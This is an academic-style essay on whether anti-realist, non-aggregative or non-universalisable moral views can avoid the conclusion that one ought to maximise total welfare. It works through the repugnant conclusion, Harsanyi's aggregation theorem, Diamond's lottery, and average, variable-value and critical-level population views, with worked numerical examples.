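# Can anti-realist or non-aggregative moral views avoid the duty to maximise total welfare?

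## The conclusion and what counts as escaping it

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which people ought to promote everyone's welfare, giving each the same consideration. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that an act is right exactly when it produces a greater total of pleasure minus pain than anything else the agent could do. In everyday cases the idea is hard to dispute, since other things equal, it is better to save five people than one. Its implications are much stranger when the numbers are large. If welfare adds up without limit, then enough beings with a tiny amount of welfare each will outweigh any population of people with rich lives, and an agent who has to choose between them ought to sacrifice the people.

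The conclusion is that an agent ought always to maximise total welfare, which is the sum of how well each individual's life goes, counting every mind, however many there are and however small each one's share. Some utilitarians accept this. Three kinds of reply from those who do not accept it challenge basic assumptions rather than just the numbers. Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts. Defenders of non-aggregative views deny that small claims add up to outweigh large ones. Other philosophers deny that moral judgements must be universalisable. Universalisability requires anyone who judges a case one way to judge every case with the same general features the same way.

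### Five claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry lists eleven separate claims inside classical utilitarianism. Most pairs of them are logically independent, so a theorist can drop some and keep the rest without contradiction. Five claims are enough to generate the conclusion:

1. Welfarism: the value of an outcome depends only on how well individuals' lives go in it.
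2. Summation: that value is the sum of the individuals' welfare.
3. Equal weight: a given amount of welfare counts the same whoever has it.
4. Full scope: every being with welfare counts, whatever its species or material, including beings that the agent might create.
5. Maximisation: an agent ought to produce the outcome with the greatest value.

The first four together give the total view, on which one population is better than another exactly when its sum of welfare is greater. If wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of individual i, the value of an outcome X is

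V(X) = Σ wᵢ, over every individual i who ever lives in X.

In *Population axiology*, Greaves expresses total welfare as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. This total makes sense only if everyone's welfare can be measured on one scale with a zero point, which philosophers usually place where a life becomes worth living.

The list does not include hedonism, the doctrine that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, because the conclusion follows just as well if welfare is the satisfaction of desires, or a set of goods such as friendship and knowledge, so long as amounts of it can be added together. One can reject any of the five separately. Someone who thinks beauty valuable in itself rejects welfarism but may still sum and maximise. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, reject equal weight. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected part of full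 scope when he said he was "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

### What large numbers do

In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel compares ten billion flourishing human beings with a much larger number of psychologically simple creatures, such as oysters, whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. Suppose each human life has a welfare of 50 and each simple life has a welfare of 0.01. The humans' total welfare is 10¹⁰ × 50 = 5 × 10¹¹, while the total for 10¹⁵ simple creatures is 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹³. The second total is twenty times the first, even though each human life is five thousand times as good as each simple one. The totals are equal at 5 × 10¹³ simple creatures, and adding more widens the gap because, as Tarsney and Thomas observe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, a sum grows in direct proportion to the number of individuals affected.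 Derek Parfit called the general result the repugnant conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one made up only of lives barely worth living.

The figures are sensitive to where the zero of the scale is set. If the zero moves up by 0.02, a change too small to notice in a human life, the humans drop from 50 to 49.98, but each simple mind drops to −0.01 and the second population's total goes from positive to −10¹³. So anyone who applies the total view to very small minds has to know quite precisely where a life starts to be worth living, which nobody knows. This is a reason for caution in practice, but it isn't an objection to the principle, since one can stipulate that the small lives are good.

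Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, extends the problem to real animals. He begins with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each, then doubles the population while taking one unit from everybody, and repeats this until each person has a single unit. Sebo describes every step as nearly doubling the total. This is not quite right near the end, because the last step, from two units to one, leaves the total unchanged, but by then the total exceeds the starting one by a factor with more than 300,000 digits. Replacing the final population with ants gives what Sebo calls the rebugnant conclusion: if ants would have more pleasure in total than humans, and we must choose between them, we should bring about the ants, all else equal. He thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory.

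The difficulty also arises for populations that already exist. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) combine two premises that they consider respectable: that the moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure, and that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so the premises, taken at face value, imply that we owe them as much moral concern as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number of humans alive. Both philosophers agree that this would be a radical demotion of humanity, but one is tempted to accept it and the other to give up or qualify the ethical premise.

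The efficiency of digital minds would add a second source of pressure. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. Software is quick to copy, may be cheap to run, and could think thousands of times faster than a brain. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Shulman and Bostrom also consider the size of minds. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total; if it grows faster, a few giant ones would. It would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were best. Shulman and Bostrom think it follows straightforwardly from a simple utilitarian view,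 assuming everyone complies, that we ought to hand all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them. They do not recommend this and look for a compromise instead.

### Who exists, and what is owed

These examples mix two kinds of choice. In a fixed-population choice, the same individuals exist whatever the agent does and only their welfare varies, while in a variable-population choice the agent also affects who exists and how many. According to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, utilitarians agree that the sum is what matters in the first kind of choice but disagree about the second. One alternative to the total is the average view, on which the population with higher average welfare is better. The average and the total always rank outcomes the same way for a fixed number of people, so agreement about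 fixed populations cannot settle which to use when numbers vary. The two rankings are opposite in the calculation above, where the averages are 50 and 0.01.

The problem remains even if we count only beings who already exist. Suppose the 10¹⁵ small minds already exist alongside the ten billion humans, and the agent has a resource that could give 50 units to each human or 0.01 units to each small mind. The totals and the verdict are the same as before. Shulman and Bostrom make the corresponding point about super-beneficiaries. A person who thinks we have duties only to existing people has no duty to create super-beneficiaries, but can't use that view to set aside their welfare once they exist.

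Showing that an outcome is better (an axiological claim) also doesn't establish that an agent ought to bring it about (a deontic claim). In the list of five, only maximisation is deontic, and it needs its own defence. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates the difference with a case called Late Train. A driverless train is heading for a man who lies unconscious on the track. A bystander can stop it with a lever, which will make all the passengers somewhat late. Curran judges that the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are. Yet if delays add up, then with enough passengers, the outcome in which the man dies contains less harm.

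Curran distinguishes axiological from deontic anti-aggregationism. On the axiological view, no number of delays is worse than a death, so letting the man die was never the better outcome. On the deontic view, letting him die may have been the better outcome, but the bystander is still forbidden to do so because the passengers' small complaints cannot be added together to outweigh his large one. Curran sets the axiological view aside as apparently implausible and works with the deontic one.

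Not all ordinary judgements support Curran. In *Types of Utilitarianism*, Chappell and co-authors point out that extremely low speed limits would save lives but inconvenience many drivers, and that most people think the inconvenience too great to justify them. People who think this seem to be adding up small inconveniences and weighing the total against deaths. A non-aggregative view has to explain why the road case differs from the railway case, or accept much lower speed limits.

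Some utilitarians reject maximisation. Chappell and co-authors imagine that Sophie can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater one. Under maximising utilitarianism, saving 999 is wrong, just as saving nobody is. A satisficing utilitarian counts an act as right if it produces enough welfare, so saving 999 may be right. A scalar utilitarian doesn't classify acts as right or wrong, only as supported by more or less moral reason. The difference could matter a lot to humans living beside super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom consider a policy that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans, who might live very well on it because of the wealth that digital minds would create. By the total view's standard, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving humans nothing. A strict maximiser must still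 give humans nothing, while a satisficer can accept the compromise. On the scalar version there is no duty to maximise, but there is still more moral reason to give the super-beneficiaries everything than to leave humans the last hundredth of a per cent.

### Where the three escapes cut

Non-aggregative views come in both of Curran's forms. The axiological form denies summation, while the deontic form can deny maximisation without denying summation, because it holds that what we owe to people does not follow from a total.

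Universalisability is a premise in an argument for some of the five claims, not one of the claims itself. According to that argument, if I must judge alike whichever position I occupy, I seem to have to give everyone's interests the same weight as my own. Rejecting universalisability therefore undermines this argument for equal weight, but equal weight might still be true for other reasons. Rejecting universalisability is also different from accepting partiality. The principle that each person should care most for their own children is agent-relative, meaning that it gives different people different aims. It conflicts with equal weight, but it is compatible with universalisability because a person can apply it to every parent alike.

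The anti-realist denies that any of the five claims is true in a substantial sense, rather than singling one out. That sounds like the most complete of the three escapes, but it may also be the least specific, because a person can believe that there are no moral facts and still wholeheartedly favour the greatest total welfare.

### Three tests

To count as an escape, a view should block the conclusion itself, not just one argument for it. Sebo's practical replies don't meet this standard. He argues that humans may deserve priority for now because we know little about how to help insects, and because humanity's survival is the means to a far larger population later. Neither reply rejects any of the five claims, and both would fail if the facts changed. Super-beneficiaries are a harder test. A view on which small claims never add up protects humans from being outweighed by many tiny minds,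 but not by one giant mind that stands to gain more than any single human stands to lose, since that mind has the strongest individual claim. Changing theories may not be enough either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that views built on rights or on human excellence could also rank humans below future beings who are more rational or more accomplished.

A person who blocks the conclusion must also be able to hold the blocking view consistently with their other convictions, and to act on it through a series of choices without undoing their own aims. Whether everyone must care about such consistency is disputed. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* traces the usual demand for consistency to the idea that reality contains no contradictions, so an inconsistent theory cannot fit the facts. An anti-realist, who thinks there are no moral facts to fit, would need some other reason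 to be consistent.

The remaining test is whether a view can move anyone to act. For a realist, failing this test might show only that people are weak or selfish. Failure matters more to someone like Carlsmith, whose best guess is that ethical thought is a very general form of deciding what to do, rather than a way of describing a moral reality. The test applies to the maximising conclusion as much as to the views that try to escape it, and the conclusion does not obviously pass. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Sebo keeps his practical recommendations mild partly because ordinary readers and policymakers are unlikely to make drastic changes for the sake of insects, microbes or server farms.

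## Harsanyi's theorem on adding up welfare

Classical utilitarians gave little defence of summation. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but did not explain why they should add them rather than combine them in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Mill, Sidgwick and, in the twentieth century, Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took summation for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He derived a weighted sum from premises about choice under risk, none of which involves adding one person's welfare to another's. Anyone who rejects summation has to reject one of those premises or show that the sum Harsanyi derived is not a sum of welfare.

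### Expected utility

Someone who takes an umbrella to work will stay dry, while someone who leaves it at home may get wet or may not. Choices like this are between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to rank lotteries. It rests on four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
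2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of C into both does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse than B.

Anyone whose ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms ranks them as if by expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with preferences over fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least. For any fruit in between, there is exactly one probability p at which she is indifferent between getting that fruit for sure and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. That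 p is the fruit's utility for Ann, with coconuts at 0 and bananas at 1. If p is 0.7 for a strawberry and 0.4 for an apple, then an even chance of a strawberry or an apple is as good for her as a 0.55 chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. The lottery's utility is therefore its expected utility, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ann's scale fixes how her preference for strawberries over apples compares with her preference for apples over coconuts, but it can't be used to compare her 0.7 with anybody else's.

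### The theorem and why it holds

Harsanyi considers a fixed group of n individuals and a moral observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of them all. He assumes that each individual's preferences obey the axioms, that the observer's preferences obey them too, and that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Economists call this last premise Pareto indifference. It follows that the observer's utility u₀ is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

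u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b, for every option x.

Two people are enough to see why. Ann may get an apple or a coconut, and Bob may get a strawberry or a coconut. Let V be the observer's utility, set to 0 when both get coconuts, and consider two lotteries that depend on one toss of a fair coin:

- Together: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
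- Apart: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Each is indifferent between them, so the observer must be indifferent as well, and the two expected utilities must be equal:

½V(apple, strawberry) + ½V(coconut, coconut) = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry).

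Since V(coconut, coconut) is 0, this reduces to

V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).

The value of what Ann and Bob get together is the value of Ann's part plus the value of Bob's. The rest of the proof ties each part to that person's own scale. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 40 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the observer must also be indifferent, so V(apple, coconut) is 0.4 × V(banana, coconut). V(banana, coconut) is Ann's weight, and the same reasoning gives Bob's. This version of the proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind without stating it, and that later proofs avoid it, but their algebra is harder and their weights may not be unique.

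A critic is most likely to object to the comparison between Together and Apart. Apart always leaves one person with the worst fruit while the other gets something better, and Together never does. An observer who dislikes unequal outcomes would therefore prefer Together, but Harsanyi's premises rule out that preference.

### Positive weights and equal weights

Pareto indifference alone does not determine the signs of the weights. An observer who wished Ann ill could give her a negative weight and still be indifferent whenever every individual is. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) shows that stronger principles rule this out. If the observer must rank x at least as high as y whenever every individual does, then no weight is negative. If the observer must also strictly prefer x whenever some individual does and none prefers y, then every weight is positive. Together, these requirements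 form the strong version of ex ante Pareto, which says that an option is better if it gives someone better prospects and nobody worse ones.

Equal weights need something more. Because the unit of Ann's scale is arbitrary, we can double all her utilities and halve her weight without changing the observer's ranking, so it means nothing to call two weights equal until there is some way of comparing people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Suppose Ann is at level w and Bob at level v, and they change places. Impartiality requires

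u_A(w) + u_B(v) = u_A(v) + u_B(w),

where the weights are already built into the utilities. Rearranging gives u_B(v) − u_B(w) = u_A(v) − u_A(w), so a move from one level to another counts for the same amount whoever makes it. The principle does presuppose that we can tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off. Mongin adds a technical point. A symmetry requirement of this kind constrains how the observer would respond to many different sets of individual preferences, so it cannot strictly be stated for the single set that Harsanyi considered.

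Harsanyi also argued for equal treatment with his impartial observer theorem, first published in 1953. The theorem treats the moral ranking as the preferences of a rational person who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. When this observer imagines being a particular person, they adopt that person's tastes and rank lotteries as that person would, a condition Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance. In a society of n people, the observer's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of being each person, divided by n. When n is fixed, dividing by n does not change the ranking, so the observer ranks outcomes by total utility.

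John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue that the parties would instead choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. Suppose one option gives two people 1.1 units of welfare each, and another gives one person 4 and the other 0. Rawls's rule selects the equal split. An observer who maximises expected welfare chooses the unequal one, because an even chance of 4 or 0 has an expected value of 2, which is more than 1.1. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains, Harsanyi's procedure treats people equally before anyone knows their position but does not rule out extreme inequality afterwards. Harsanyi thought his 1955 theorem taught us less about the nature of morality than this thought experiment did, but he valued the theorem because it rested on philosophical assumptions he called "almost trivial".

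### An observer who sums square roots

Those assumptions exclude some attractive views. An observer who cares more about gains to people who are badly off might value an outcome at the sum of the square roots of people's welfare. Suppose one option gives each of two people a welfare of 1.1 for sure, and the other is a fair coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. The sure option is worth √1.1 + √1.1, or about 2.10, while the toss is worth √4 + √0 = 2 however the coin lands. This observer picks the sure option, although the toss gives each person an expected welfare of 2 instead of 1.1. If people's prospects are as good as their expected welfare, both people have better prospects with the toss, so the observer has violated ex ante Pareto.

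We can apply other rules to the same choice. The rank-weighted rule below comes from *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2003). For two people, it adds a quarter of the better-off person's welfare to three quarters of the worse-off person's.

| Observer's rule | Sure (1.1, 1.1) | Coin toss | Premise violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected welfare | 2.2 | 4 | None |
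| Expected sum of square roots | 2.10 | 2 | Ex ante Pareto |
| Expected rank-weighted welfare | 1.1 | 1 | Ex ante Pareto |
| Sum of square roots of expected welfare | 2.10 | 2.83 | Independence |

The last rule gives extra weight to people with poor prospects, rather than to people who end up badly off. It respects ex ante Pareto, but it values (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 2 each and a fair coin toss between them at 2.83. Independence rules this out, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as either.

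An observer who sticks with the square roots can defend her ranking. She knows before the toss that it will end in (4, 0) or (0, 4), and she ranks both below (1.1, 1.1). If she follows ex ante Pareto, she will choose a lottery that is certain to produce an outcome she considers worse than the sure option. Each person's willingness to gamble may seem less important once it is clear that one of them will lose. But if she imposes the sure option on two people who both want the toss, it is hard to say for whose sake she is doing it. Blackorby and colleagues describe such a ranking as one in which social rationality trumps individual rationality. Views that compare people's claims one by one face a similar conflict with ex ante Pareto when an option imposes small risks on many people.

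Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that relaxing ex ante Pareto slightly still leaves the observer's utilities close to a weighted sum. Suppose she sometimes ranks x below y although everyone likes x at least as well as y, but never by more than ε on her own utility scale. Then her utility for any option is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

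The square-root observer illustrates the result when each person's welfare can range from 0 to 4. She values a sure (1, 1) at 2. She values a one-in-four chance of (4, 4), with (0, 0) otherwise, at only 1, although each person's expected welfare is 1 in both cases. No other conflict in this range is larger, so ε is 1, and her utility is always within 0.5 of (total welfare + 1)/2. To depart much further from every weighted sum, she would have to override everyone's preferences by a larger margin in some choices.

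### Diamond's lottery

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the independence axiom in 1967. In his example, two people, A and B, have equal claims to a good that cannot be divided. One policy gives it to A, and the other allocates it by a fair coin toss. If the observer is indifferent between A and B having the good, independence implies that she is also indifferent between the coin toss and giving it to A. Many people think the toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

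Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out what follows if Diamond is right. They keep expected utility for the individuals and the strong Pareto condition, but replace independence for the observer with two weaker axioms. The first is that if two options are equally good, swapping their chances in a lottery between them makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The second is that an even toss between two equally good options is strictly better than either if someone prefers the first and someone else prefers the second. Given continuity, the observer must then rank options by a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities that favours balanced prospects. An example is the sum of these expected utilities plus the product of each pair. With utility 1 for getting the good and 0 for not getting it, giving it to A scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, while the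 toss scores ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving moral value to artificial randomisation leads to highly counterintuitive policies. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he described the principles behind expected utility as "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "A gets the good after a fair toss" and "A gets the good by decree" count as different outcomes. The observer can then prefer the toss without violating independence. If unfair treatment is itself bad for B, the sum of welfare already includes that harm. If it is bad for nobody, the observer prefers one outcome to another although each person is equally well off in both, so she has to give up Pareto indifference instead.

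Diamond's example is convincing as a case about fairness, but it does little to stop small benefits to many people from outweighing a large benefit to one. Suppose everyone is at 0, and a resource could give one person a utility of 1 or give each of many others 0.01. An observer who sums utilities prefers the many once there are 101 of them. With the quadratic function just described, 74 are enough, because benefits count for more under it when they are spread out. So the worry that small gains to many will outweigh a large loss to one person is no reason to prefer the quadratic function to the sum.

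### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem come from how people rank lotteries, while a utilitarian wants to add up how well people's lives go. If a person prefers whatever is better for them, the two measures must rank outcomes in the same order, but they can differ in how much better one outcome is than another. Weymark adds that the weighted sum in the theorem depends on which numbers we use to represent preferences. If we replaced everyone's utilities with their cubes, the new numbers would rank the options in the same order, but the observer's utility would no longer be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

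The square-root example assumed that people's prospects are as good as their expected welfare, an assumption that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis. Suppose instead that the value of each person's prospects is the expected square root of their welfare. Then the toss is worth ½ × √4 + ½ × √0 = 1 to each of them and the sure option is worth √1.1, about 1.05. Everyone now has better prospects with the sure option, so the observer who sums square roots satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. The observer must be a utilitarian if individuals ought to be neutral about risks to their own welfare, and a prioritarian if they ought to be cautious.

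Bernoulli's hypothesis is not obviously true. It implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given impartiality, the premises imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. That is some reason to favour risk neutrality, though a cautious person is unlikely to find it decisive.

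Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the dispute is about words. She imagines people moving cubic boxes through doorways who wonder whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. They can't answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. She thinks "well-being" was probably indeterminate in a similar way before decision theory. People agreed, more or less, about which lives were better, but their usage didn't fix a precise scale for how much better. On her view, Harsanyi could therefore stipulate that differences in well-being are differences in utility as lotteries reveal it, still be talking about well-being, and prove that the good is a weighted sum of well-being in that sense. She accepts the separate criticism that he did not establish equal weights.

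Greaves presents her account of what "well-being" means as tentative, and she grants that Sen and Weymark would be right if the word already referred to a different scale. Some hedonists think it does. They would measure pleasure by counting the smallest differences a person can notice, and this count might not match anyone's ranking of lotteries.

*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives a more formal answer. It starts with a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by the sum of welfare, measured on whatever scale classical utilitarians had in mind. It then assumes that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference. Under some technical conditions, Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that differences in lottery-based utility must then be proportional to differences in welfare,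 and that any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. A prioritarian can resist the assumption that the ranking can be extended in this way. If each person's prospects are ranked by the expected square root of that person's welfare, no extension of the classical sum satisfies Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin say that they are answering Sen's charge of irrelevance, not establishing utilitarianism.

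Sen and Weymark's objection may show that Harsanyi did not prove utilitarianism, but it leaves aggregation in place, so the outcome of this debate matters less for large numbers than one might expect. In the earlier choice between giving 50 units to each of ten billion humans and 0.01 to each of 10¹⁵ small minds, suppose that everyone starts at 0. If we add up the square roots of welfare, helping the small minds is about 1,400 times as good, instead of 20 times, since 10¹⁵ × √0.01 is 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁰ × √50 is only about 7 × 10¹⁰. A function that gives larger gains more than proportional weight could favour the humans here, but a large enough number of small minds would still outweigh them, as long as each small gain counts for some fixed amount.

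### Preferences without moral facts

Harsanyi's premises can be read as claims about what is better or as claims about preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in reading them as claims about what is better for individuals and what is better overall. Someone who thinks there are no facts about what is better can dismiss the premises on that reading. But Harsanyi, like most of his commentators, wrote about preferences, so his theorem also applies to people who don't believe in moral facts. If they have preferences about how things go for everyone, and those preferences satisfy the premises, they rank options by a weighted sum whether or not they think the ranking is true. Harsanyi held a similar view about comparisons between people, writing in 1955 that a rational and impartial person "must likewise act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of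 utility", even without enough facts to make them objectively.

Anti-realism alone therefore does not block the argument. Anti-realists still have to say which premise their own preferences violate. They may have more freedom than realists, since they can treat each premise as optional. Defenders of the axioms often reply that people who violate them are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to them but leave them where they started with less money. Ex ante Pareto has no such defence, because it expresses a particular kind of concern for other people, which a person can lack without being inconsistent.

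The theorem also requires less of such a person than it may appear to. A complete egoist satisfies all Harsanyi's original premises, with a weight of 1 on herself and 0 on everyone else. She is indifferent whenever everybody is indifferent, because she is one of those people. A mother who cares a little about strangers and a great deal about her children can satisfy even strong ex ante Pareto by using positive but unequal weights. Equal weights follow only if she is also impartial, and expected utility theory does not require that. Even with unequal weights, however, enough small gains to strangers will outweigh a large loss to her child if she gives each stranger a positive weight that does not shrink as their number grows.

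An anti-realist might find completeness the easiest axiom to drop. They may have no preference between some pairs of lotteries, and there would be no moral truth to fill the gap. The economists Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences in papers of 2013 and 2015. They represent a person's preferences by a set of utility functions, so that one option is better than another if and only if every function in the set agrees. This may leave many comparisons open. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) starts from a different axiom and derives rules for combining incomplete preferences that respect some kinds of unanimity the earlier rules do not. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas relate individual and social rankings still more generally, requiring only that a ranking be transitive and count each option as at least as good as itself.

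### Population size and the duty to maximise

Harsanyi's premises compare lotteries over the lives of a fixed group of people, which leaves two gaps between his theorem and the duty to maximise total welfare. One gap concerns populations of different sizes. Pareto principles depend on comparing each person's prospects across options. Blackorby and colleagues hold that if a person exists in only some of a lottery's possible outcomes, one cannot meaningfully say how good the lottery is for them. Their version of Harsanyi's axioms ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare for each fixed set of people, but implies nothing about how to compare sets of different sizes.

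They fill this gap with a separate principle, that at some fixed level of welfare, the critical level, adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The value of an outcome is then Σ(wᵢ − α), where α is the critical level. Setting α at 0 gives the total view, which ranks the population of small minds above the population of humans. If α is 1, the humans are worth 49 × 10¹⁰ and the small minds −0.99 × 10¹⁵, so the humans rank higher. Both values of α are consistent with all of Harsanyi's assumptions. So is ranking populations by their average welfare, which Mongin reports was Harsanyi's own favourite rule. The theorem therefore cannot by itself establish the repugnant conclusion.

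The other gap is between ranking options and being obliged to choose the best one. If the theorem is about value, its conclusion is that one option is better than another, which a satisficing or scalar utilitarian can accept. So can the bystander in Curran's railway case, who may think the man's death the lesser harm and still refuse to allow it. This position is harder to hold if the theorem is about preferences. If the bystander's overall preferences satisfy Harsanyi's premises, and give each passenger a positive weight that stays the same as the number of passengers grows, then with enough passengers he prefers to let the train run on. He could explain a refusal by saying that he also cares about not letting people die for others' convenience, regardless of the effect on anyone's welfare. But then he would sometimes prefer one option to another when every individual is indifferent between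 them, which violates Pareto indifference.

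## Views on which the value of lives does not simply add up

Harsanyi's theorem implies nothing about populations of different sizes, so a person can accept it and still deny that enough slightly good lives are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Parfit found an argument that makes this hard to deny. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, simplifies it to three premises:

1. Benign addition: making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, produces a better population.
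2. Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two populations contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, then that one is better.
3. Transitivity: if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

Huemer applies the premises to three populations.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
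| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The 100 million people of A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Compared with A, A+ gives each of the original people one more unit and adds 99 million lives worth living, so it is better by benign addition. Z makes everyone equal and raises the average from 2 to 3, so it is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism. By transitivity, Z is better than A. Each step raises the total by 100 million, although no premise requires us to prefer a population for its total alone.

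The final level can be as low as we like. Suppose we start with the million people at 101 and add 12 billion at 0.001 instead of 99 million at 1. The total is 113 million, or about 0.0094 each if shared equally. Putting everyone at 0.01 is therefore an improvement by the second premise, and we have the repugnant conclusion. The same construction works whenever Z's total exceeds A's, even slightly, so Huemer takes the argument to support the total view as a whole.

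Huemer defends benign addition by asking what the people concerned would want. The original million gain a unit each, and the newcomers would rather live at welfare level 1 than not live at all. Even someone who ignores the newcomers' welfare should favour A+, since it is better for everybody else. Huemer thinks only someone who considers equality bad in itself could reject non-anti-egalitarianism, but some views described below reject it for a different reason.

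He defends transitivity with a money-pump argument and a second argument about combinations. Suppose P is better than Q, Q than R, R than S, and S than P, and that the four are independent of one another. Having P and R is better than having Q and S, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But having Q and S is also better than having P and R, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. Each combination would be better than the other, which is absurd.

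### Averages, diminishing value and thresholds

Anyone who wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The next table applies five rules to Huemer's populations, with values in millions except for the averages.

| Rule | A | A+ | Z | Premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 | None |
| Average | 100 | 2 | 3 | Benign addition |
| Variable value | 90.9 | 18.2 | 27.3 | Benign addition |
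| Critical level of 10 | 90 | −800 | −700 | Benign addition |
| Lexical, with a threshold at 40 | (100, 0) | (101, 99) | (0, 300) | Non-anti-egalitarianism |

The average view ranks A far above A+ because the newcomers lower the average. Its worst result is what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people who suffer than to add a larger number of happy people. Starting from A, adding one person at −10 lowers the average by about 0.00011, while adding three people at 50 lowers it by about 0.00015. The average view therefore ranks creating one life that is worse than nothing above creating three very good ones. If the small minds already exist, the view also provides no way to avoid maximising total welfare, because it ranks outcomes for any fixed population the same way the total view does.

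Variable value views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are meant to combine the attractions of the total and average views. The value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by g(n), where n is the number of people and g rises with n but levels off below a ceiling. The table uses g(n) = 10n/(10 + n), with n in millions. For small populations, g(n) is close to n, so the rule gives nearly the same values as the total view. Since g never reaches 10 million, a population at level 3 is always worth less than 30 million, however large it is, while A is worth 90.9 million.

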